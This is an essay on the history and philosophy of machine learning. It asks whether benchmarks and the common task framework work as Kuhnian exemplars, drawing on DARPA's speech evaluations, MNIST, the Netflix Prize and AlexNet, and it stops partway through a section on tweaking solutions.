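# Benchmarks and the common task framework as Kuhnian exemplars in machine learning

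## The common task framework and Kuhn's exemplars

The common task framework is a way of organising research in machine learning, where systems learn rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many research groups work on the same problem with the same data, and a referee scores their systems on data that none of the groups has seen. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted this arrangement for speech recognition in the 1980s, and other fields then adopted it too. The benchmark, a looser version of the arrangement, is now the usual way to compare systems. It consists of a defined task, a dataset and a metric, which is a formula that turns a system's answers into a score.

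In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn examined how members of a scientific community learn to do research and come to agree on what counts as doing it well. A large part of his answer was the exemplar, a concrete solved problem from which newcomers learn to recognise and solve others. Students of mechanics, for example, start with the inclined plane and the pendulum. Students of machine learning may start with benchmarks in much the same way, and this may account for some of the field's progress. If so, a younger field in search of common ground might benefit from benchmarks of its own. One such field is AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

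### From training data to a score

The usual definition of the framework comes from a Stanford statistician, David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). It has three ingredients:

- a public training dataset, which gives for each observation a list of measurements and a class label;
- enrolled competitors, whose common task is to infer from those data a rule that predicts the label;
- a scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on a sequestered testing dataset and reports, objectively and automatically, how accurate it was.

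One example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in each image. The measurements are the brightness values of the pixels, and the label is the correct digit. Suppose a group submits a crude rule that classifies a new image by finding the training image most similar to it, pixel by pixel, and copying that image's label. The referee runs the rule on the withheld images, compares its answers with the true labels, and publishes the share it got right. A rival group reads the score and the description of the method, then submits its own rule with a better way to measure similarity. For example, the new measure might allow for digits that lean to the left.

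The crude rule also shows why the referee has to withhold data. It would be right on almost every training image, because the closest match to any training image is that image itself. Its score on those images therefore wouldn't measure how well it works on new handwriting.

The referee's arithmetic has a general form, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write out. For a rule $f$, an evaluation set $D_e$ of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a metric $\ell$, the empirical error is

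$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),\, y_i).$$

For the digits, $\ell$ is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so $\hat{R}(f)$ is the fraction of mistakes. People want to know the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average error on fresh digits from the same population. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, $\hat{R}$ is a reasonable estimate of $R$ if the evaluation data are independent of the competing rules, are drawn independently from a single population, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. Withholding the test data protects their independence from the rules, though competitors can weaken it by using earlier scores to design new systems. Even a very good estimate applies only to digits from that population. Whether it supports claims about reading handwriting in general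 is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the property it is said to measure.

The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or about thirteen mistakes on an evaluation set of 10,000 images. Researchers regard the task as essentially solved.

MNIST is a benchmark, but it does not quite meet the strict definition of a common task. Anyone can download its evaluation images with the labels attached, so researchers score their own systems, and only good conduct keeps the test data out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka say a predictive benchmark has four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by their scores. Donoho's list for the common task framework includes a referee, which theirs lacks, but no leaderboard. A field can therefore have many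 benchmarks but few common tasks, and evidence about benchmarks does not automatically apply to common tasks, or vice versa.

The referee is less prominent in the writings from which the idea came. Donoho credits the name to the computational linguist Mark Liberman, who described a "common task method" in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition. In that method, competing groups share an automatic metric and a body of material for both training and testing. Liberman's later one-sentence definition, in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), mentions a formal metric, shared training data and an open competition, but not withheld data. The basic idea is older than DARPA's programme. Freiesleben and Zezulka find many of its principles in Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and Highleyman mailed his dataset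 to other researchers.

Donoho calls the framework, combined with a culture that judges models by their predictions, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He holds that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. He supports this with a list of successes, including machine translation, fingerprint recognition and information retrieval, but does not count the fields that tried the framework without success. The correlation may also have another source, since tasks that are easy to score automatically suit both the framework and learning algorithms.

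### How a solved problem teaches

Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous but left its meaning unclear. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, found at least twenty-two uses of it in his book. According to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, he later complained that he had ended up applying it to "the whole bloody tradition". In his 1969 Postscript, he distinguished two meanings, which he named "disciplinary matrix" and "exemplar".

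The disciplinary matrix is what the members of a scientific community share, and it explains why they communicate easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. Kuhn describes four parts of it but does not claim the list is complete. Symbolic generalizations are formulas that members use without dispute, such as $f = ma$ or Ohm's law. Models range from convictions about what the world contains (heat is the motion of the particles that make up a body) to convenient analogies (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls). Values guide judgement, such as the values that predictions should be accurate and that quantitative predictions are preferable to qualitative ones. The fourth part is exemplars. Members need not agree on everything in the matrix. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared the laws of combining proportions but disagreed, sometimes vehemently,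 about whether atoms existed.

Kuhn first used "exemplars" to mean the worked problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters. He then added some of the solutions that researchers later find in journals. All physicists begin with the same exemplars: the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets. Their exemplars diverge as they specialise. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use Schrödinger's equation, but they share only its elementary applications.

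On the usual view a student first learns the theory and then practises it on problems. Kuhn thought that this put the knowledge in the wrong place, and he pointed to something that students regularly report. They read a chapter, understand it perfectly, and cannot do the exercises. The difficulty goes away when they see that an exercise resembles one they have already solved. Take $f = ma$. For a falling body it becomes

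$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2},$$

for a simple pendulum it becomes

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2},$$

and for a gyroscope it takes a form in which the original is hard to make out at all. A student who knows only the three letters has no way of telling which quantity in an unfamiliar situation is the force, or how to write the version that fits. Kuhn therefore calls the formula a law-sketch. The ability to fill it in comes from examples.

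Kuhn's historical example is a series of three problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on a second slope, however steep. He learned to see the similarity to a pendulum with all its mass at a single point, which also swings back up to the height it fell from.

Christiaan Huygens then wanted to know how a real pendulum swings, with its mass spread over an extended body. He imagined the body as many of Galileo's point-pendulums, joined by bonds that could be released at any moment in the swing. Once released, each point would rise separately, some higher than others, but their common centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which the whole body's centre of gravity had begun to fall. This allowed Huygens to solve his problem.

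Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a hole in a tank like Huygens's pendulum. He considered how far the centre of gravity of all the water, in tank and jet together, sinks in an instant. He then imagined every particle of water flying separately upward as high as its speed would carry it, which must raise the centre of gravity by exactly as much as it sank. In the simplest case, a wide tank whose surface hardly moves, the sinking is equivalent to one small parcel of water dropping a depth $h$ from the surface to the hole. A parcel that leaves the hole at speed $v$ could rise to a height of $v^2/2g$. Setting the two equal gives $v = \sqrt{2gh}$.

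All three problems use a single law, which people at the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn argues that memorising this sentence is close to useless for someone who has not worked through problems like these, because they cannot identify the "descent" and the "ascent" in a tank of water. He calls what the examples teach "tacit knowledge", a phrase he borrows from Michael Polanyi. Jed Buchwald, a historian of physics who studied under Kuhn, similarly writes in *Thomas Kuhn* that the most characteristic elements of a scientific practice are the least obvious, and that people have to learn them by comparing cases.

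### Puzzles and schools

Exemplars make possible what Kuhn calls normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles using methods and standards that their community does not dispute. They measure achievement by the problems they solve, know which problems the community has already solved, and are slow to reopen them. They can work on esoteric detail because they take the foundations of their field for granted.

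Before a field matures, several schools compete to dominate it, each with its own approach. Then a notable achievement wins most people over, and the number of schools falls, usually to one. Writers on science call the earlier stage preparadigmatic. In the Postscript, Kuhn said that the schools of this period do have paradigms, correcting the impression his book had left, and that the kind of paradigm changes as the field matures. A mature field's paradigm "identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution", and assures a clever enough researcher of success. This test is more demanding than having shared examples, and a benchmark might meet only part of it. A dataset and a metric certainly identify a puzzle, but it is much less clear whether they contain any clue to its solution.

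Kuhn held that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners before it belongs to a subject. He therefore advised anyone looking for a paradigm to find the group first (perhaps a hundred people, sometimes far fewer) and then see what its members share. Machine learning as a whole is probably too large a group. The people who worked on one speech-recognition task in one decade are nearer the right size.

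### Who calls it a paradigm

Donoho uses Kuhn's word "paradigm" freely. He calls the common task framework (CTF) the "CTF paradigm" and regrets that outsiders miss its "paradigmatic nature". The passages that define and defend the framework do not mention exemplars, and nothing in them depends on Kuhn. But one of his remarks comes close to Kuhn's idea of an exemplar. He reduces the skill a newcomer needs to the question "can we download and productively tweak a set of scripts?" A newcomer who does this learns by modifying somebody else's solution, roughly as Huygens did with Galileo's.

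Liberman likewise credits Jelinek with helping to create "the standard research paradigm" in a wide range of fields, and says that the common task method produced a research community with shared goals and assumptions. He adds that speech and language researchers "have come to take this paradigm for granted". This closely resembles Kuhn's description of a mature science, but the resemblance may be accidental, since none of the six works the obituary cites is by Kuhn.

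Liberman also uses "paradigm" in other senses. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) uses "research management paradigm" to mean a way of running a programme. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) refers to "paradigm changes every few decades", meaning the succession from logic to statistics to deep neural networks. The common task method outlived the change from statistics to deep neural networks, so it cannot be a paradigm in the same sense as those approaches. Liberman may invoke Kuhn in other work, but his definitions of the method do not depend on Kuhn. The claim that benchmarks are exemplars is therefore an interpretation of what Donoho and Liberman report, and it needs its own evidence.

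### The case of alignment

Some alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic because its groups disagree about what could go wrong with advanced AI, and therefore about which problems to work on and what would count as solving them. These researchers also see no result that every group accepts as solving part of the problem and teaches to newcomers as an example to follow.

Whether common tasks could help alignment research, as Liberman says they helped speech research, depends on two questions. The first is whether benchmarks worked as exemplars in machine learning, teaching researchers how to see and solve new problems, or only provided a way to score systems. The second is whether they would work as exemplars for alignment, where a referee would first need a way to score whether a system pursues what people intend.

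## How participants describe the DARPA speech evaluations

The usual account of the common task framework's origins rests on the memories of people who helped build it. The most influential of them is Mark Liberman, who took part in DARPA's language programmes from the mid-1980s. In *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, Liberman (2015) describes the speech evaluations as a late response to one man's complaint that the field was not doing science.

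### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce was an executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, and his views carried weight because he had supervised the team that built the first transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee that reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee thought little of the computer translations of the time and wrote that research money should go "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". It also held that science should come before engineering, and that the challenges of the new linguistics were comparable to those of particle physics, at a much lower cost. Funders took the report as an implicit case against machine translation. By Liberman's account, American funding for the field went to zero and stayed there for more than twenty years.

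Pierce criticized speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. This time he spoke only for himself and was much ruder. He argued that a machine that could type whatever it heard would need intelligence and knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. He also complained that a typical researcher convinced himself he could solve "the problem", built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and left behind nothing that others could rely on. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and thought that glamour and deceit had blinded the researchers as much as their funders.

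Donoho, who says he follows Liberman closely here, adds that Pierce's examples of glamour included approaches to translation based on Noam Chomsky's theories of language. This is in some tension with the committee's praise for the new linguistics. Perhaps Pierce respected linguistics as a science but distrusted it as a basis for translation software. DARPA eventually followed the committee's advice about short-range goals but not its advice to put science first.

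### The 1970s project and the gap in funding

DARPA first approached speech through artificial intelligence. Its Speech Understanding Research project paid several groups to build systems that would work out what a speaker meant, mostly using hand-written rules. Liberman dates the project to 1972–1975 and says that DARPA came to see it as a failure and ended the funding after three years. He says there was no American research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

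Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech group, which attended the project's meetings but did not compete. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled that the project lasted six years and was declared a success because it had "met its goals". The quotation marks are his, and he plainly thought the goals were too easy. His group measured the difficulty of a recognition task by its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser has to choose among at each point. He put the perplexity of the project's task at about 2 and that of IBM's first task at about 7. He also complained that the project's participants had used a "false measure" of difficulty, a plain average of the number of words that could come next.

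Jelinek was speaking at an award ceremony more than thirty years after the 1970s project, and he may have confused it with a later one. He says the project used questions such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", which come from a set called Resource Management. Speech researchers generally associate that set with DARPA's programme of the late 1980s. If he did confuse the two, his figure for the difficulty of the 1970s task is also doubtful.

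His memories of his own laboratory are probably more reliable. IBM kept working on speech throughout the gap in government funding, using the statistical methods that later prevailed. Around 1978 the group gave up artificial sentences and began trying to recognise sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. By 1984 its system, Tangora, ran at close to the speed of speech, although speakers had to pause between words and the group had to train it separately for each speaker. The group also taught its methods to outsiders, in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986.

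### The remedy

DARPA had good reason to want a better way of judging the work it funded. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication data, many of the agency's programme managers in the 1980s lacked the technical knowledge to assess AI projects themselves. Researchers also had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the managers. The managers therefore judged projects by watching for nervousness in the speaker and boredom in the audience.

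In Liberman's version, Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme in 1985 to meet Pierce's objections. A neutral agency would apply a fixed metric to shared data to guard against glamour and deceit. Participants would have to reveal their methods to the sponsor and one another when they presented their results, so that the work produced knowledge.

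The organisers began a project of this kind by working out a detailed task definition and evaluation plan with the researchers, then publishing both. A neutral agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. The organisers also released two sets of data. Researchers trained their systems on the first and tested them on the second, the "development test" data, as often as they liked. The organisers withheld a third set until the periodic public evaluations. Liberman's shorter definitions of the common task method leave out the withheld data, but this fuller account treats both the withheld data and the neutral agency as essential.

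The idea of testing speech recognisers on common terms was in circulation among engineers before the DARPA programme started. In 1985 David Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards (which became NIST in 1988), published an article on how to assess recognisers. He thought that nobody could yet specify a definitive test, but that tests would provide useful benchmark data and "informative, though limited, predictive power" if laboratories used widely available recordings, followed similar procedures and documented what they did. He argued that tests on private recordings with poorly documented procedures gave outsiders little objective information. George Doddington of Texas Instruments also made an early comparison of rival recognisers. DARPA's contribution was to make common testing a condition of a research programme.

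Accounts also differ on which DARPA manager deserves the credit. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, who had only a small budget in 1985 and proposed a competition that would immediately show what the money had bought. They write that Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the potential of Sears's approach and organised the first competition in 1987.

The surviving records suggest that Sears managed DARPA's speech recognition programme in the early years. *Speech Recognition* (1987) contains the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held in San Diego that March. Its organiser, Lee Baumann, names Commander Sears as the programme's manager and reports that Sears opened the meeting by telling the group that performance evaluation would get considerable attention. According to a 2020 special issue of AI Magazine on DARPA's part in AI, Wayne was a programme manager at the agency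 from 1988 to 1992 and again from 2001 to 2005. Jelinek remembered that Wayne was already working at DARPA in 1987, so he may have been there for some time before he had the title. These records don't show who first had the idea for the evaluations, but they make it unlikely that Wayne was in charge in 1985. If Sears started the scheme and Wayne expanded it as his successor, that would explain why people remember Wayne.

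### Word error rate

The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript in whatever way produces the fewest errors. It then counts the substitutions $S$ (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions $D$ (a missing word) and the insertions $I$ (an extra word), and divides by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

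$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose someone says "show the ships that were in port on May third", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "show ships that were in fort on May the third". It has deleted the "the" before "ships", substituted "fort" for "port", and inserted a "the" before "third". Three errors against ten spoken words give a word error rate of 3/10, or 30%. Eight of the ten words were correct, but the measure also counts the inserted word as an error. Otherwise, a recogniser could improve its score by outputting extra guesses. Because insertions count, a recogniser that outputs many extra words can have an error rate above 100%.

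The three errors count equally, although only "fort" might mislead anyone. Koch and Peterson say people at the time acknowledged the measure was crude. It ignored a word's meaning, how often people use it and how much the rest of the sentence depends on it. But anyone who ran the same program on the same transcript would get the same number, which made the score more reproducible than a manager's impression of a nervous speaker.

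Many people still disliked the scheme. According to Liberman, sceptics who agreed with Pierce said that you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. Researchers grumbled that it was like being back in first grade, where somebody tells you exactly what to do and then tests you over and over.

### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Koch and Peterson describe the first competition as a match between two systems. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and BBN, a research company, entered one that used a statistical method called the hidden Markov model. BBN won by a small margin, to everyone's surprise. The next year the organisers invited five more teams, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based system decisively.

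A Carnegie Mellon group's description of part of its system in DARPA's proceedings shows what "rules" meant in practice. The system first divided the sound into segments and gave each a set of possible labels, such as "b" or "s". It then compared these with a dictionary of pronunciations. People who knew phonetics had written more than 150 rules to expand each dictionary entry to cover the ways people really talk. One rule let an "ee" sound between a consonant and another vowel shrink to a "y". Applied to "Columbia", it added a three-syllable pronunciation to the usual four-syllable one. The system also penalised matches that relied on sounds of implausible length, such as a "b" shorter than 3 milliseconds or longer than 30.

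A statistical recogniser gets such knowledge from recordings. IBM's formulation, which Jelinek sets out, is the simplest to follow. Given a sound signal $A$, the recogniser looks for the string of words $W$ that is most probable:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

The first factor, the probability that a person who said $W$ would produce the sound $A$, comes from hidden Markov models. These treat a word as a chain of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing various sounds and of passing to the next state. Training sets these probabilities to fit recorded speech. The second factor is the probability that anyone would say $W$ at all. IBM estimated it by counting how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text. For example, "in" and "inn" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate them, but the counts will make "in" much more probable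 after "ships were", without anyone having to write a rule for that case.

The contrast between the two entries was a little less sharp than this suggests. Carnegie Mellon's system also used statistics, multiplying and adding probabilities for its labels, and people still had to choose the structure of the hidden Markov models. The teams differed in personnel and engineering as well as philosophy, so a single contest could not show which of these differences mattered.

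The margin in the first contest is also unclear, because Koch and Peterson give no scores. As a rough guide, suppose each system got 10% of the words wrong on a test of 1,000 words. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead would be very weak evidence that one system was better. The second contest is better evidence, since it had more entrants and a clearer result.

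The workshop papers support the outline of the story. DARPA's March 1987 proceedings include a paper on BBN's complete continuous-speech system, papers on parts of Carnegie Mellon's system, and two papers by Pallett on the procedures and material for that month's "benchmark tests". Baumann also mentions a dress rehearsal in March and a demonstration planned for October, either of which could have been the contest that people remember.

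Other details of Koch and Peterson's account fit less well. They say that the winner of a competition would get the grant, but nine organisations, among them MIT, SRI International and Texas Instruments, came to San Diego to report on a year's research within the programme, so a contest later in 1987 can hardly have decided who took part. The referee, the National Bureau of Standards, was also less detached than "neutral" implies. Pallett's colleagues at the Bureau presented their own research at the workshop, including a program that tracked the resonances of the voice. They did not present a complete recogniser, so there is no sign that the Bureau scored its own system, but it belonged to the community whose work it scored.

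For Koch and Peterson, the contests mattered because they used a crude number to settle an argument that years of debate had not. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system and had an obvious interest in the outcome, told them that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". The contests persuaded people to adopt a method that had existed for more than a decade. Jelinek recalls that the best recogniser in DARPA's 1970s project, Dragon, already used hidden Markov models, and that two graduate students had built it at Carnegie Mellon.

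### What Liberman saw in the results

DARPA and others later used the same arrangement for translation, speaker identification, information retrieval and many other tasks. Drawing on thirty years of experience, Liberman reports that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. He says that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and that a gain of 1% is worth celebrating. He also says that shared data are crucial, that researchers reuse them in unexpected ways, and that the field has mostly avoided glamour and deceit.

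Liberman gives no formula for the first regularity, but one way to write it is

$$E_t = E_\infty + (E_0 - E_\infty)(1 - r)^t,$$

where $E_0$ is the error rate at the start, $E_\infty$ is the floor and $r$ is the share of the remaining gap that disappears each year. If a task starts at 40% errors with a floor of 10%, and a fifth of the gap disappears each year, the error rate is 34% after one year, about 20% after five and about 13% after ten. Large gains come early, and later researchers have to work hard for small ones.

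Nobody knows the floor in advance. One of Liberman's examples is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Around 2000, progress on it had stalled at word error rates of 20–30%, and an observer could reasonably have taken that for the floor, but error rates later started to fall again. A curve with an adjustable starting point, rate and floor will fit almost any series of scores that falls and then flattens out, so the regularity predicts poorly when progress will stop, even though it describes past progress well. Liberman's examples are also tasks that people kept working on, since abandoned tasks would leave no thirty-year curve.

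He gives three reasons why the arrangement worked. First, funders could see progress from year to year and had grounds to keep paying. Second, the scoring was automatic and the code was public, so each group could try a change, score it on the development data and keep it if the number improved. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Third, shared methods and results created a culture that many groups valued enough to join without funding.

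Liberman also describes how the method favoured statistical approaches. Speech is full of ambiguities like "in" and "inn", and a system scored on resolving thousands of them in effect has to guess which word is more likely. Statistical methods do this well and improve with more examples. Groups that used them therefore wanted larger shared datasets, which made taking part more attractive. If this is right, the metric influenced which approaches flourished as well as measuring them.

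Liberman compares two conferences to show how far the culture spread. At the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing, in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published dataset or a formal evaluation metric. At the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods. The two meetings were of different kinds, but that doesn't explain a change from none to all. The comparison is good evidence that researchers changed how they worked, but it isn't evidence of whether the change improved their systems.

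### Donoho's claim and the Netflix Prize

Donoho claims more broadly that machine learning has succeeded essentially where people applied the framework systematically. He includes deep learning, tracing the excitement over it to victories in competitions that followed the framework's rules. He takes the history from Liberman, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The publication records that can be used to test Donoho's claim belong to a later part of this history.

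As part of this claim, Donoho argues that a prediction rule must already have passed a test to win a competition, so it is essentially ready for immediate deployment. In a footnote to that sentence, he admits that Netflix never used the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize. This exception is awkward because the prize is his leading example of the framework.

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang 2024) describes a contest that Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, opened in October 2006. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and kept back three million for scoring. A public leaderboard showed competitors' progress on one test set, and Netflix kept a second test set private so that nobody could tailor a system to it. More than 50,000 people entered. In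 June 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% mark by combining 104 algorithms.

Netflix's engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the effort of running such a complicated system. The company's needs had also changed. It had launched its streaming service in 2007 and could now see what customers watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what would keep customers watching had become more useful than predicting how many stars they would give a film. The contest had worked as designed, with a fixed metric, withheld data and a clear winner, but the result was of little use to Netflix.

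Karen Spärck Jones, a British pioneer of information retrieval, objected more generally that the measures used in evaluations of this kind left out users and context. A transcript with a 30% word error rate might be good enough for someone who wants to find every recording that mentions ships, but dangerous for someone who has to act on it. A sponsor could reply that the task definition should specify who the users are and what they need. That is a fair reply when the sponsor knows these things and they stay the same, but for Netflix they changed within three years, even though it knew its business very well.

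### How far the recollections can be trusted

Liberman says that this "obvious way of working" was new to many people in the 1980s. However, an earlier group of researchers had already discovered much of it. Around 1959, Bill Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punched cards. Orr and Kang date the sharing of the data to 1963, when Highleyman offered a copy to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage.

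The value of common data was apparent almost at once. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated it on their own data, it recognised only 19.6%. Bledsoe then tried the shared data, training his system on the characters of 40 writers and testing it on those of the remaining ten. This was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data. Highleyman never meant his cards to become an official standard. He called them an "unintended, incomplete" and temporary standard, and thought that a proper one would need much more care. His group had shared data and a common measure, but no sponsor required anyone to use them and no referee kept the test answers secret.

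Details have also changed as later writers retold the story. Liberman's slides attribute the remark about water and gasoline to unnamed followers of Pierce, but Orr and Kang attribute it to government agencies. Orr and Kang also call Pierce the inventor of the transistor, though he supervised the team that built it. These slips are small, but they show that little is gained by counting the books and articles that contain the story, since most of them lead back to the same few people.

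The people who describe the evaluations also had a stake in them. In 1992, Liberman helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes shared data for language research. According to AI Magazine, he and Wayne wrote the account of language technology for its issue on DARPA's achievements. Jelinek traces the consortium to his 1987 visit to DARPA, when IBM needed more annotated text and he persuaded Wayne's superior that the country did too. Each of them probably remembers his own part accurately, but a history made up of such memories will include many founders and few people who lost a contest and left the field.

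Participants are the best evidence on some matters. They know what funders feared, what researchers complained about, and that laboratories began to score themselves every hour, which published papers would be unlikely to record. They could not observe how speech recognition would have developed without the evaluations. Digital text, computing power and statistical methods all improved over the same thirty years. Liberman lists these as causes too, and says only that the change in culture was "probably more important". AI Magazine adds steady funding over many years, which was partly a result of the evaluations.

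IBM, the nearest thing to a comparison case, built a dictation system with a 5,000-word vocabulary before DARPA's contests began. That counts against any claim that statistical speech recognition needed the common task framework to exist. But IBM had been teaching its methods to outsiders since 1980, and Koch and Peterson report that the rule-based approach lost its standing only after the contests of 1987 and 1988. If their chronology is right, other researchers had learned the method from IBM's courses, and the contests gave them a reason to use it.

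## Whether a benchmark does the work of an exemplar

The case for calling benchmarks exemplars starts from Donoho's remark that newcomers need to download some scripts and tweak them productively. Some scripts contain a baseline solution to a task, and others contain the procedure for scoring one. Donoho says that using them requires no math, and he compares the skill to the laboratory skills of an experimental scientist.

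In one of his examples of a tweak, a script estimates how several measurements vary together, using a standard formula that a few outliers can distort. A newcomer swaps in a formula that resists outliers, reruns the script and checks whether the results have improved.

Donoho also quotes the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1962, the year Kuhn's book appeared, that all sciences "must teach their apprentices how to think about things" in the manner of their own field. Tukey thought that physicists learned this through years of close contact with masters of physics, and that data analysts had far less such contact. Shared scripts may partly make up for this, because a newcomer can inspect and change every step of an expert's work without meeting the expert.

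Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributed the speed of recent progress in machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and holding competitive challenges. Where all three are easy, a researcher can repeat another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then start changing it. Donoho also reports that students in a Stanford course disliked a founding statistical paper on their topic. One complaint was "I don't know how to tweak or improve a theoretical generative model", meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arise. He heard this from a single doctoral student, so it is weak evidence, but the complaint resembles the difficulty of the students Kuhn described, who could do little with a theory until they had a solved problem to copy.

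### The puzzle, the value and the solved problem

A benchmark combines several things that Kuhn kept apart. In the ImageNet contest, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, systems had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The photographs and the task make up a puzzle. The metric is the share of photographs a system gets wrong. It sets accurate prediction as a value and does not measure speed, simplicity or whether anyone understands how the system works. Neither the puzzle nor the metric shows researchers how to classify a photograph.

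In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet showed researchers how to do well on ImageNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. But its makers trained it on graphics cards, which let them go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. Anyone who studied AlexNet could learn what kind of network to build, how large to make it and what hardware to use. On Kuhn's definition, AlexNet's solution is therefore the exemplar, since ImageNet alone is only an exercise without a worked solution.

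Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, use "exemplar" in much the same way. They study "model-types", families of systems such as neural networks or decision trees. In their view, researchers commit to a model-type because of its exemplars, great successes that they take as a sign that it will do well on other problems. They treat AlexNet's win, for example, as an exemplar of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

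A field can have a puzzle and a metric without a solved problem that anyone can study. Donoho's examples are the Netflix Prize and some DARPA contests in recognising faces and other biometric data, where competitors could keep their code and methods secret. Competitors learned their leaderboard rank but not necessarily how the winner had achieved its score. He adds that a winning method might be a set of random tweaks that came out ahead through noise. DARPA's speech evaluations were more open, since participants had to explain their methods to one another. Even so, in Donoho's experience, people who try to rebuild a system from a written account keep finding steps that nobody wrote down.

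Even shared code may not be enough, because people can't learn much by tweaking a script that doesn't run. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends Donoho's practices to psychologists, cites a replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows were reproducible.

Some solved problems also spread without a benchmark. Seurat is a software package for studying gene activity in single cells. Its makers published it with data and tidy code that other biologists could easily apply to their own experiments. A biologist working with Donoho at the time went, within a few meetings, from asking whether to trust the new tool to telling him that nobody would take him seriously without it. Donoho looked at some competing packages and concluded that Seurat had won because it was the easiest to reuse. He mentions no leaderboard. This is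 one man's recollection, but it suggests that researchers can settle on a worked example without a metric that ranks it as the best.

A benchmark is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an exemplar, though it may well help create one. Researchers across a field can use the scores to see which entry deserves study, and newcomers can use them to check their own attempts quickly, much as students use the answers at the back of a textbook.

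A paradigm, as Kindi reads Kuhn, also guarantees that its problems have a stable solution. A dataset and a metric give a weaker guarantee. In the chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn imagines a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. It would probably defeat anyone, so it cannot test skill. He does not count it as a puzzle, because a puzzle must have an assured solution. People labelled ImageNet's photographs, which shows that people can name the objects in them but not that any learning algorithm can. Researchers got that assurance from AlexNet.

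### Tweaking a solution and seeing a likeness

People who tweak scripts may not learn in the way Kuhn described. Donoho describes two operations that account for much of the research in machine learning. A researcher can wrap an existing system, by adding a step before or after it, or tweak it, by varying its settings systematically and keeping the best combination. Software already automates some of this. A program can try a thousand settings and keep the best one without identifying any resemblance between problems.

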